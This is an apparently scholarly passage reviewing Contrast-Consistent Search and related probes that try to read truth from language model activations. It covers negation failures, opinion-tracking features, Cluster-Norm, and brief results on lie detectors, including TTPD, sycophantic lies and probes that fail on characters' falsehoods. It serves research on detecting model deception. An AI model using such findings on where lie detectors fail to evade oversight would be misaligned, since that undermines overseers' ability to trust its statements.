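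These tasks cannot show whether the feature was truth or opinion, because they are not tasks that most people get wrong. For example, a truth variable and an assertion variable would classify film reviews as positive or negative in nearly the same way.

Burns and colleagues came closer to separating a model's knowledge from its output by trying to mislead the model. They began each prompt with absurd questions and answers, including one that placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon. A model that imitates its context should then give more wrong answers, even if its activations still contain the right ones. The calibrated accuracy of UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent.

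The result is hard to interpret because Burns and colleagues found that prefixes with correct answers had a similar effect. They acknowledge that the prefix may have lowered accuracy because it was unlike the text the model was trained on. The other models mostly kept their accuracy, so they provided only a weak test of CCS's robustness. The experiment shows that a probe can remain accurate when a model's output gets worse, but not that it can distinguish an imitated falsehood from the truth.

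The tests also favoured CCS by using balanced data, in which each answer was right about half the time. Normalisation depends on this balance. Suppose the activations contain a number that is +1 after a right answer and −1 after a wrong one. If the right answer is always "yes", that number is +1 in every "Yes" text and −1 in every "No" text. Subtracting each group's average then makes the number zero everywhere, which removes the information about truth as well as wording.

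*Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) reports that label imbalance can make CCS fail, and argues that the method may therefore not be truly unsupervised. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested CCS on whether solutions to school mathematics problems were correct. As expected, it did much worse after training only on correct solutions. But after training only on incorrect ones, it did at least as well as with balanced data, which they could not readily explain.

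### Every yes-or-no feature can reach the minimum loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss cannot single out truth. Let *h* be any feature that assigns 1 or 0 to each question. It could be 1 when the right answer is "yes", when a believer in a flat Earth would say "yes", or when the question has an even number of letters. Their first theorem concerns the probe

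*p*⁺ = *h*(*q*) and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*(*q*).

Substituting these values into the loss gives:

- Consistency: [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = (*h* − *h*)² = 0.
- Confidence: min(*h*, 1 − *h*)² = 0, because either *h* or 1 − *h* is 0.

The loss cannot be negative, so this probe is optimal. Its final answer is ½[*h* + (1 − (1 − *h*))] = *h*, so it answers every question according to *h*. A real probe uses σ, which never outputs exactly 0 or 1 but can get as close as we like with large enough weights.

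The CCS loss therefore excludes none of the possible sets of answers to the questions.

To cover imperfect probes in the second theorem, Farquhar and colleagues first correct an asymmetry in the confidence term, which rewards probabilities near 0 but not near 1. The original loss is 0.13 for the pair (0.9, 0.3) and 0.05 for its mirror image (0.1, 0.7), although both are equally consistent and confident. They replace the term with min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻, 1 − *p*⁺, 1 − *p*⁻)², which gives both pairs a total loss of 0.05.

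For any probe and any list of answers, there is another probe that gives those answers and has exactly the same loss. To construct it, we replace *p*⁺ with 1 − *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ with 1 − *p*⁻ wherever the original probe disagrees with the list, which reverses its answer. The consistency loss stays the same because *p*⁺ + *p*⁻ − 1 only changes sign before it is squared. The confidence loss stays the same because it is the square of the smallest of *p*⁺, *p*⁻, 1 − *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻, and the replacement only reorders these four numbers.

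### Which features are realistic rivals

The theorems prove that these probes exist but, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, not that a search will find them or that a linear probe can express them. A linear probe can use only information that the activations encode linearly.

A probe that detected only a property of the question, such as its topic, would not meet this requirement. That property is the same in both halves of a contrast pair, so the probe would give both halves the same probability, and the pair (1, 1) has a loss of 2. To follow *h*, the probe has to detect whether the answer at the end matches *h*.

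A model can use features that track whether an answer matches the facts or a speaker's opinion, but it has little use for one that tracks whether "Yes" goes with an even number of letters. A probe is therefore less likely to find the theorem's most arbitrary features instead of truth than it is to find an opinion. However, some probes in one of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments did follow a random word added to the prompt.

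The main dispute is over how many realistic rivals there are. Burns's essay hypothesized that a future model would represent only a few truth-like features, one of which would be actual truth, so researchers would need only a little more information to pick it out. Farquhar and colleagues disagree because they expect a model of internet text to benefit from representing superstitions and the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people. Each set of beliefs could satisfy the same rules as knowledge.

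### Why the search favours prominent features

If many features have the same minimum loss, the outcome depends on which one the search reaches most easily. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, studied this by removing each term of the loss in turn. They used Meta's Llama 2 7B and five datasets on which CCS works well. The figures are accuracies averaged over 30 random starts.

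| Dataset | Full CCS loss | Confidence term only | Consistency term only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Spanish–English translations | 99% | 96% | 64% |
| Locations of cities | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% |
| Film reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% |

Removing the logical rule barely lowers the probe's accuracy, but removing the confidence term ruins it. Burns and colleagues introduced the confidence term to rule out the useless solution in which every probability is 0.5. Schouten and Bloem tried to prevent that solution in other ways, by fixing the length of the probe's weight vector and by excluding directions in which the activations do not vary. Neither change restored the accuracy, so the confidence term must do something besides prevent that solution.

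In their explanation, a linear probe is confident only when its total before applying σ is large, whether positive or negative. Such totals are easiest to get in a direction along which the activations vary a lot, so the confidence term steers the search towards the most prominent features. With consistency alone, the search tends to find directions in which the activations barely vary. Both probabilities then stay close to 0.5 and sum to one, but they give almost no information about the question.

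Another feature may be more prominent than truth. CCS did little better than chance on one dataset, in which the model had to choose the more likely cause or effect of an event. The direction that best fitted the contrast pairs tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. After "The host served dinner to his guests", for example, it separated "His guests went hungry" from "His guests were gracious". The second-best direction picked the more plausible answer 70 per cent of the time.

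### How much the logical constraint adds

Principal component analysis can directly test whether the CCS loss is needed. It finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, called the top principal component. Burns and colleagues subtracted one vector in each normalised contrast pair from the other and used the top component of the differences as a probe. Its accuracy averaged 70.1 per cent, against 71.2 for CCS.

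In every case Farquhar and colleagues tested, CCS and the top component also agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would. For example, two independent methods that are each right 80 per cent of the time would agree on 68 per cent of questions, because they would both be right on 64 per cent and both wrong on 4 per cent. Some of the extra agreement could be because certain questions are hard for any method, but the similar accuracies also suggest that both methods usually find the same feature.

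Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the consistency condition does not do much. That is true of the explicit loss, but the subtraction already contains a version of the negation rule. Let *A* and *B* be the values of the "Yes" and "No" halves along some direction. Schouten and Bloem discuss the identity

Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*).

The two variances are large when the values are spread out, which corresponds to confidence. The covariance is negative when the halves take opposite values, which corresponds to consistency. If both halves have a variance of 4 and always take opposite values, the total is 16. If they always take the same value, as they would for a feature like the topic, the total is zero. Building contrast pairs and subtracting one half from the other therefore removes many features unrelated to the answer before anyone applies a logical loss.

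The explicit constraint does make a difference in some cases. When Schouten and Bloem read the activations at the full stop after the answer instead of at the answer itself, the top component's accuracy fell almost to chance on three datasets, while CCS stayed accurate.

| Dataset, read at the full stop | Top component | CCS (median) | Relative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 56% | 92% | 93% |
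| Locations of cities | 51% | 98% | 99% |
| Amazon reviews | 53% | 93% | 93% |

In these datasets, truth was only the second or fourth most prominent difference between the halves. The last column shows Schouten and Bloem's own method, which looks for a direction in which the two halves cancel out *relative* to how much the activations vary there. It needs no random starting point and always gives the same result. Consistency can therefore help find truth when another feature is more prominent, as long as that feature is less consistent across negation. An opinion that reverses neatly between "Yes" and "No" would not meet that condition.

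### Many probes that fit equally well

Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, asked whether CCS finds a unique direction. After fitting a probe, Roger ran the search again, requiring the new direction to be at right angles to the old one, and repeated this until there were 20 directions. On UnifiedQA, accuracy fell from 92 to 91 per cent after the first repetition and declined only slightly over the rest.

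In a reply beneath the post, the CCS team questioned whether the 20 directions were different features. If true and false statements form two well-separated clusters in a space with thousands of dimensions, many planes can divide them. For example, if every true statement sat at the point (1, 1, …, 1) and every false one at (−1, −1, …, −1), each coordinate alone would separate them perfectly, although there is only one distinction to find. Another of Roger's results fits this reading. Removing the single direction that joins the average true statement to the average false one left later probes no better than chance. The 20 directions show that CCS does not locate truth precisely, without showing that the model contains 20 competing versions of it.

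Roger also showed that part of the method's apparent success comes from a high baseline. Untrained random linear probes averaged 75 per cent accuracy on some easy datasets, partly because researchers tried both ways of assigning "true" and "false" to a probe's outputs and reported the better score. The CCS team replied that raising accuracy from 75 to 95 per cent still removes four-fifths of the errors.

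On questions outside the training set, CCS probes often confidently rated both "Yes" and "No" as true, or both as false. This is the finding that is hardest to reconcile with the logical account. The probes' loss on these questions was sometimes higher than 0.2, the loss of a probe that gives 0.4 to every text (0.04 + 0.16). Although the probes broke the rule used to find them, their answers were still usually right, because the final step compares the scores for "Yes" and "No". For example, a probe that gives 0.99 to "Yes" and 0.90 to "No" has a loss of 1.6, but the average of 0.99 and 1 − 0.90 is 0.545, so it still answers "yes".

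Roger suggests that more data or stronger limits on the probe's weights might reduce this problem. The CCS team did not consider it serious, because an unsupervised method can train on the same questions it has to answer. They also thought accuracy mattered more than the loss. That is a reasonable defence of CCS as a way to sort answers into two groups, but it means giving up the idea that the probe's obedience to logic identifies it as a truth variable.

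Some of Roger's results support CCS. A single probe trained on several datasets did about as well as separate probes trained on each, so the method does not merely pick up a different quirk in each dataset.

### CCS in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now use CCS mainly as a baseline for newer methods and as a tool for studying activations. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) compares it with internal coherence maximization (ICM), which searches for true/false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. The comparison uses the best layer for CCS and the better of its two directions on each benchmark.

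| Benchmark | CCS | ICM |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 63.0% | 90.9% |
| Alpaca (comparing chatbot replies) | 53.0% | 68.0% |

The most relevant result is that CCS did worse on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA than on mathematics. If the negation rule separated truth from assertion, CCS should have done especially well on misconceptions. This comparison cannot show why CCS failed, because the two benchmarks differ in many other ways.

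Contrast pairs have held up better under criticism than the CCS loss. Farquhar and colleagues, whose criticism was the most severe, still think the pairs may be useful for studying what a model represents. Schouten and Bloem use them to check a dataset. Their method ranks directions by how strongly the two halves of each pair cancel, and if one direction scores well above the rest, the pairs probably isolate a single feature. CCS tended to be unreliable where several directions had similar scores, so the ranking gives researchers some warning without labels. However, a single clear feature could still represent an opinion rather than truth.

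Canavan and colleagues tested CCS and several other methods on Llama 3.1 models under conditions closer to real use, and none performed reliably. In one test they mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political value judgments, which have no agreed truth value. A good truth variable would give confident scores to the mathematics and uncertain scores to the politics. Every method that used no labels for these tasks gave scores of similar confidence to both, even when it ranked correct solutions well above incorrect ones. CCS is particularly prone to this error because of its confidence term.

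They also tried adding a few facts to the logic by fitting a probe to both the CCS loss and easy, labelled comparisons of numbers, which serve as anchors. The combination sometimes did better than CCS alone, but not reliably. Such failures would be hard to notice in practice, because people would use the probe mainly on questions whose answers they don't have.

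## Whether internal truth features obey logic

Searching a model's activations for a logically consistent feature makes sense only if the model has a truth feature that behaves logically. CCS, for example, relies on a feature that takes opposite values on a statement and its negation. Researchers have checked this assumption by fitting probes to labelled statements and then testing them on negated, combined or reworded versions.

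These experiments test different properties. A probe fitted on simple statements may also distinguish true from false negated statements but still give incoherent probabilities. Another probe may give coherent probabilities based on information that the model doesn't use to produce its answer.

### Probes that failed on "not"

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell designed an early probe, a small neural network trained on statements such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya". In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt it for Meta's LLaMA 30B and tested it on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table shows its accuracy at the model's fourth-to-last layer.

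| Test statements | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Original statements | 82.1% | 76.6% |
| Negated, after training without negations | 37.3% | 46.0% |
| Negated, after training that included the originals and negations from the other subject | 56.8% | 62.9% |

About half the negated statements are true, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. A probe that ignored "not" would be wrong wherever it had been right about the original statement, and would score about 18 per cent on the negated facts. The actual score of 37 per cent suggests that negation affected the probe, but not enough to reverse its answers.

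Adding negations to the training data helped only somewhat. But in the test on scientific facts, the training set had just 550 negated statements alongside about 16,000 others, so the probes could do well in training by relying on a feature that works only on statements without "not".

Levinstein and Herrmann also ran CCS on LLaMA 30B, pairing each sentence with its negation. At the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.968 for sentences without "not" and 0.035 for sentences with it. Its loss was only 0.009, but its accuracy was 55 per cent, because it had mostly learned to detect negation. Normalising the two groups of sentences separately should have hidden this difference. The normalisation may have failed because the probe had a hidden layer, so it could detect more than a shift in the average, although they report similar results with other settings.

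They argue that coherence cannot separate truth from properties such as "true and commonly believed", because the probability that a statement has such a property and the probability that it lacks it must sum to one. But a probe for the property would score each half of a contrast pair separately. It would give the claim about learning styles 0 because the claim is false, and its denial 0 because the denial is true but unpopular, so the pair would sum to 0 instead of 1. The negation rule therefore excludes this mixture of truth and popularity, which breaks the rule where most people are wrong, but it does not exclude majority opinion itself.

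### A second direction

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal* (2024), explain the failure on negations geometrically. They found a plane within the activations in which true and false statements separate, but affirmative and negated statements separate along different lines. Two directions account for this:

- The *general truth direction* is positive for true statements and negative for false ones.
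- The *polarity-sensitive direction* does the same for affirmative statements but reverses for negated ones.

The polarity-sensitive direction therefore tracks whether a statement would be true without its "not". For example, "Berlin is not the capital of France" is true, but the direction groups it with false statements because "Berlin is the capital of France" is false. A feature that depended only on whether "Berlin" and "capital of France" belong together would behave this way, much like the memory-based feature in Ravfogel and colleagues' small model.

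Suppose the general direction contributes 1 unit to the separation between true and false affirmative statements, and the polarity-sensitive direction contributes 2. A probe trained only on affirmative statements points along the line that separates the true ones from the false ones, so its score is a statement's value along the general direction plus twice its value along the polarity-sensitive direction.

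| Statement | General | Polarity-sensitive | Score of the affirmative-only probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin is the capital of Germany (true) | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Berlin is the capital of France (false) | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Berlin is not the capital of France (true) | 1 | −2 | −3 |
| Berlin is not the capital of Germany (false) | −1 | 2 | 3 |

The probe gets both affirmative statements right and both negated ones wrong. If the two contributions have lengths *g* and *k* and lie at right angles, a true affirmative statement scores *g*² + *k*² and a true negated one scores *g*² − *k*². The probe therefore gets negated statements wrong only when *k* is larger than *g*.

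A probe that used only the general direction would get all four right. Its scores for a statement and its negation would also be exact opposites, so σ would turn them into probabilities that sum to one.

Bürger and colleagues trained on both affirmative and negated statements to find the general direction. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes their classifier, TTPD, as fitting one direction to the truth labels and another to whether a statement is negated, then combining the two scores. *Truth is Universal* reports that TTPD detected lies told by a Llama 3 model in realistic scenarios with 95 per cent accuracy, compared with 79 per cent for an ordinary linear probe and 73 per cent for CCS.

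In an online discussion of the paper, a reader asked whether the general direction might be a mixture of other features that would stop working on, say, French text. Bürger replied that this was possible, but that the direction had also worked on new topics, new types of statement and the realistic lies.

### How far probes transfer

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a probe's transfer to negated statements depends on the model. They fitted four kinds of probe to affirmative statements on six subjects, including animals, cities and chemical symbols, then tested the probes on negated versions of the same statements.

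| Model | Subjects on which probes transferred |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues count a transfer as successful if the AUROC is above 0.5. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and a successful probe may do only slightly better. In the geometric account, a probe passes this threshold when the general direction contributes more than the polarity-sensitive one. The results therefore suggest that the general direction becomes relatively stronger in more capable models.

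Bao and colleagues conclude that the failures Levinstein and Herrmann found came from the model rather than the probe. They report that Llama 2 7B clearly separated true from false statements on only one of the six subjects, Spanish translations. But a probe trained without negations can also miss a general truth direction even when the model has one. Bürger and colleagues found such a direction in Llama 2 13B, a model on which Bao and colleagues' probes failed for two subjects.

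A control experiment showed that the probes did not create the truth feature. On statements about animals, probes of Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 1.0 with the model's trained weights, but only 0.50 to 0.58 with random weights.

The probes also transferred to statements joined by "and" or "or". On Llama 3.1 8B, every probe had an AUROC above 0.5 on every subject, although "or" was harder on three of the six. A comment on the blog post *How well do truth probes generalise* similarly notes that probes had never transferred well to or from "or" statements about cities.

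These tests do not show that the feature represents the meanings of "and" and "or", because a feature that only counted the true parts of a sentence would also pass. It would give true "and" statements 2 and false ones at most 1, and it would give true "or" statements at least 1 and false ones 0. Within each set, every true statement would score higher than every false one. But this counting feature would give a score of 1 to both "Paris is in France and Rome is in Japan", which is false, and "Paris is in France or Rome is in Japan", which is true. Detecting this problem would require scoring the two kinds of sentence together.

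Probes trained on simple statements also worked on question answering. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge, the results were nearly the same whether the model was given five correct examples or two correct and three wrong ones. Bao and colleagues also sampled answers to trivia questions from Llama 3.1 8B and kept only those that the probe rated as probably true. This raised accuracy from 55.3 to 64.1 per cent. The probe kept 80.3 per cent of the answers, removing only about a third of the wrong ones and 7 per cent of the right ones.

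### From transfer to coherent probabilities

A probe can transfer perfectly to negated statements and still be incoherent. Suppose it gives every true negated statement a probability of 0.9 and every false one 0.8. Its AUROC on them is 1. But if it gives "Berlin is the capital of Germany" 0.95 and the negation 0.8, the two probabilities sum to 1.75 instead of 1.

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, developed Polarity-Aware CCS to measure how well a probe's scores fit together. They pair a "safe" statement with a "harmful" one that contradicts or opposes it, and add "Yes" and "No" to each. A CCS probe then gives four scores: *s*⁺ and *s*⁻ for the safe statement, and *h*⁺ and *h*⁻ for the harmful one. Agreeing with one statement should be like rejecting the other, so *s*⁺ should equal *h*⁻, and *s*⁻ should equal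 *h*⁺. The researchers use two measures:

- Polar-Consistency = ½[(*s*⁺ − *h*⁻)² + (*s*⁻ − *h*⁺)²] × sign(*s*⁺ − *h*⁺) × sign(*h*⁻ − *s*⁻)
- Contradiction Index = *s*⁺*h*⁺ + *s*⁻*h*⁻

Polar-Consistency is zero when the matching scores are equal and negative when the "Yes" and "No" scores favour different statements. The Contradiction Index is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. The first three rows below are Sadiekh and colleagues' illustrations, and the last applies their formulas to a probe with no information.

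| Case | *s*⁺ | *s*⁻ | *h*⁺ | *h*⁻ | Polar-Consistency | Contradiction Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the safe statement | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Favours the harmful statement | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| Contradictory | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |
| No information | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |

The first two rows score almost the same, so the measures do not show which statement the probe rates as more likely to be true. The last row is coherent but has a Contradiction Index of 0.5, because the index penalises uncertainty as well as contradiction.

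Sadiekh and colleagues tested 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters. As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed Polar-Consistency by 0.27 on average and the Contradiction Index by 0.32. Switching between strict negations and a mixed set that included looser opposites changed them by only 0.03 and 0.07. The scores therefore seem to depend on the meaning of "not" and not just on having an extra word.

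This comparison covers only layers where the probe separated safe from harmful statements with at least 62.5 per cent accuracy, about half the layers in the larger models. Even in layers with at least 75 per cent accuracy, the median Contradiction Index was 0.41. A perfectly coherent probe would score 0.41 if it assigned about 0.71 to one statement and 0.29 to the other, so the separation was often modest.

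The pairs also test something other than truth. For example, one pair contrasts "Women are effective leaders in many fields" with "Women are too emotional to lead". A feature for what is socially acceptable to say would separate these two statements well, and it would represent what people assert.

Evidence on paraphrases is mixed. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) examines an "honesty direction" in models trained on wrong answers. The direction had an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on the original questions but only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases. Replacing individual words lowered the AUROC about as much as translating the questions into another language and back, so the direction probably depended on details of the original wording. A direction in models with this unusual training may be more fragile than an ordinary truth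 feature.

In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested entailment by putting a supporting or contradicting sentence before a statement and checking whether the probe's output changed as it should. The probes generally responded to the context, but they also often responded to contexts that should have made no difference to the statement's truth.

### Whether the model uses the feature

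Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, treat coherence as one of four criteria for calling an internal feature belief-like:

- *Accuracy*: the feature is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer.
- *Coherence*: it obeys logic or the probability axioms, gives paraphrases the same value and works on compound sentences.
- *Uniformity*: the same way of reading the feature works across subjects.
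- *Use*: the model relies on the feature, as it would on a belief, to decide what to write.

A feature can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree. Researchers test whether a model uses a feature by changing the model's activations. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, for example, asked a model whether a statement was true, shifted its activations along a candidate truth direction and checked whether its answer changed.

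Herrmann and Levinstein suggest looking beyond true/false questions. If researchers push the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", a model that uses the truth feature might advise someone to take a newspaper instead of an umbrella in the rain. Herrmann and Levinstein caution that the effects of a belief also depend on the model's goal, since accurate beliefs help with both honesty and deception.

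Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, found groups of directions that reliably reverse models' answers to factual questions. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four criteria. In large models, probes were accurate, and shifting activations along the probes' directions reliably changed behaviour. Training probes on diverse data also produced directions that worked across subjects. Coherence was only moderate, however, so a model can use a feature that follows logic imperfectly.

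A probe can also handle logic better than the model's answers do. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), negating statements did not affect how well probes separated true statements from false ones, but it made the model's true/false judgments less accurate. Liu, Casper and colleagues argue in *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) that such disagreements can arise without the model lying, although some researchers have interpreted them as lies.

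Evidence that the model uses a feature does not show that the feature represents truth rather than opinion, because changing a feature that represents what people believe could also change the model's answer to "Is this statement true?"

### Interpreting failures and successes

A probe's output may differ from what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann compare a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts contain information from the uncle, but they are not his beliefs, and he doesn't act on them. If the forecasts are incoherent, the fault could be the forecaster's rather than the uncle's. Similarly, a probe that fails on negations may have relied on the polarity-sensitive direction even though the model also has a general one.

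*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) gives a similar explanation for another failure. Probes that worked on five basic types of truth had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, and on lies that go against users' expectations. But a single probe trained on all of these types could do well on each of them. The paper concludes that the earlier probes had only partly recovered a general truth direction.

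A probe trained on every type could also be combining several narrower features. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, argue that the directions for different tasks are at right angles, so the model would have no single truth direction. A failure counts more strongly against the model if it persists across various probes trained on many affirmative and negated statements, and if the model's own answers are also inconsistent.

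Passing the tests would show that a model has a feature that obeys logic on the kinds of statement tested. But most of these datasets, like the original CCS tasks, cannot separate truth from opinion. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that researchers need settled claims to label their data reliably, and on those claims "true" coincides with "accepted by the scientific community". Bao and colleagues acknowledge that their probes probably capture the overlap between facts and widely accepted beliefs.

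A harder test would use statements on which truth and belief differ. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight probes on models playing characters with false beliefs and found that many of them failed to flag the characters' falsehoods.

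## Consistent features that track an opinion, a persona or an implanted belief

Researchers can test whether a probe tracks truth or opinion by creating cases in which the two disagree. They add an opinion to the text, train a model to make mistakes while playing a character, or teach it a false fact. Because they know both the right answer and the planted one, they can check which of them the probe's output matches.

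### A random word and a stated opinion

Farquhar and colleagues began with contrast pairs of prompts about film reviews, in which one prompt called the review "positive" and the other "negative". They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest, then fitted probes to the activations of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Besides CCS, they tried two methods that have no term for logical consistency in their loss. One takes the top principal component, and the other, k-means, sorts the differences within pairs into two clusters.

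All three methods classified the reviews well until the extra words were added, when accuracy fell to chance. With the extra words, the top component and k-means mostly sorted the prompts by whether the word was Banana or Shed. CCS gave mixed results over 50 runs that differed only in the probe's starting weights, but many of its probes identified the random word with 100 per cent accuracy. On another dataset, where the task is to identify a text's topic, the right answer was more prominent than the random word, and the methods often still found the right answer.

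Both halves of a pair end with the same random word, but subtracting one half from the other doesn't necessarily remove the word's effect. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* that the word can change how the model represents the label before it. Suppose that along some direction the "positive" half exceeds the "negative" half by 3 units in Banana prompts and by 1 unit in Shed prompts. Normalisation subtracts the average difference, 2 units, from every pair, which leaves +1 in each Banana pair and −1 in each Shed pair. A probe along this direction gives the two halves opposite scores, as the negation rule requires, but its answers depend only on the random word.

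An opinion is easier to mistake for a belief than the word "Banana", so Farquhar and colleagues next added one to the prompt. The new prompt introduces Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. After the review comes "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random, and then the question "What do you think?" The two halves of the contrast pair give the two possible answers. All the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion and did badly at classifying the review itself. A probe trained on labels still worked well, so the activations still contained the right answer. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, was more resistant, and the researchers had to repeat Alice's opinion several times to get a similar effect.

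There is a duller explanation, which Farquhar and colleagues raise themselves. The probe may only detect whether two label words match.

| Alice's opinion | Reply in this half | Do the words match? |
|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | yes |
| positive | negative | no |
| negative | positive | no |
| negative | negative | yes |

A detector for matching words gives opposite answers to the two halves of each pair, so it satisfies the CCS loss. It also reproduces Alice's opinion every time without representing Alice. If Alice instead said that she "loved" or "hated" the film, the labels would no longer repeat her words, which would help to distinguish a word-matching detector from a feature for her opinion. Either explanation counts against the CCS loss as a test for truth, but only a feature for Alice's opinion would support the more worrying claim that models contain ready-made features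 for what people believe.

### An opinion that Alice never states

Another experiment avoids the matching words. Each prompt shows Alice choosing between two topics for each of three short texts, followed by a new text she has not yet answered. In the biased version, Alice avoids the topic "company" even when it is right, because she is an anti-capitalist. One prompt in each contrast pair ends with Alice saying "Choice 1", and the other ends with her saying "Choice 2".

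Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla followed Alice's opinion and gave the wrong answer for texts about companies. The probes did relatively well on the other topics, so they had not failed at the task as a whole. The top component and k-means mostly gave the right topic. CCS, the method with an explicit consistency term, was therefore the easiest of the three to mislead in this experiment. The other two methods may have been lucky, since their input also contained a clear split between company texts and the rest.

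The prompt is ambiguous because the sentence to complete is about what Alice says. If she avoids "company", a completion that gives her wrong topic is true, so a probe that follows her could be tracking the truth of the completed sentence. The result does show that the CCS loss doesn't determine whether the probe tracks the text's actual topic or what Alice says it is.

Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the effect on three smaller models. In one of them, Mistral 7B, the accuracy of the model's own answers on company texts fell from 96 to 39 per cent when Alice avoided "company". The top component still classified all of these texts correctly, and most CCS probes also stayed accurate. No CCS probe consistently gave Alice's wrong answer.

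Here the output follows a character while the probe follows the facts, which is the separation CCS was meant to achieve. Laurito and colleagues suspect that smaller models represent Alice's implied opinion less prominently. That would fit the results for T5-FLAN-XXL, which is also much smaller than Chinchilla and also had accurate probes. But the models differ in training as well as size, so the explanation remains a guess. If it is right, CCS would become less safe as models improve.

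### Removing the planted feature

Cluster-Norm, the method that Laurito and colleagues propose, tries to remove a distraction before the search begins:

1. Average the activations of the two halves of each contrast pair.
2. Sort these averages into clusters.
3. Normalise the two kinds of half separately within each cluster, instead of across the whole dataset.
4. Fit CCS or another unsupervised probe as usual.

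Every pair contains one right answer and one wrong one, so you should not be able to tell from the average which is which. You can still tell whether the prompt contains "Banana", or which opinion Alice gave. In the numerical example above, Cluster-Norm would subtract 3 units from the Banana pairs and 1 from the Shed pairs. This would leave both at zero, so the probe could no longer use the random word.

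The table gives accuracy on the reviews for Mistral 7B.

| Method | With random words | With Alice's stated opinion |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53% | 56% |
| CCS with Cluster-Norm | 77% | 77% |
| Top component | 51% | 68% |
| Top component with Cluster-Norm | 81% | 69% |
| Probe trained on labels | 94% | 85% |

CCS gains more than 20 points in both experiments but still falls short of the labelled probe. In the second column, less of the gain comes from removing Alice's influence than it seems. On Mistral, only a few of the ordinary CCS probes had tracked her opinion, and most had tracked neither her opinion nor the sentiment of the review. Her influence was often clearer on the other models Laurito and colleagues tried, but still weaker than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. Cluster-Norm usually helped on those models too, though not on the small model Phi-2.

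The wording of the prompt can also affect how well unsupervised probes work. Farquhar and colleagues asked Chinchilla to judge answers to TruthfulQA questions with three different prompts. The default prompt asked whether an answer was true. A "literal" prompt added an instruction to take each question literally and avoid common myths, and a "professor" prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith who had received those instructions. Unsupervised probes did poorly with the default prompt and better with the other two. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that had found the model's knowledge shouldn't be sensitive to such details.

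Laurito and colleagues found many of the TruthfulQA questions ambiguous, so they repeated the test on Mistral with CommonClaim, a collection of statements that includes many misconceptions.

| Method | Default | Literal | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 66% | 73% | 76% |
| CCS with Cluster-Norm | 65% | 74% | 76% |
| Top component | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| Probe trained on labels | 81% | 81% | 81% |

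The probe trained with labels does equally well with all three prompts. So the activations apparently contain about as much information on truth in each case, and the wording changes how easily a search without labels finds it. The professor prompt did not make Mistral's own answers more accurate either. They were right 65 per cent of the time with that prompt and 72 per cent with the default.

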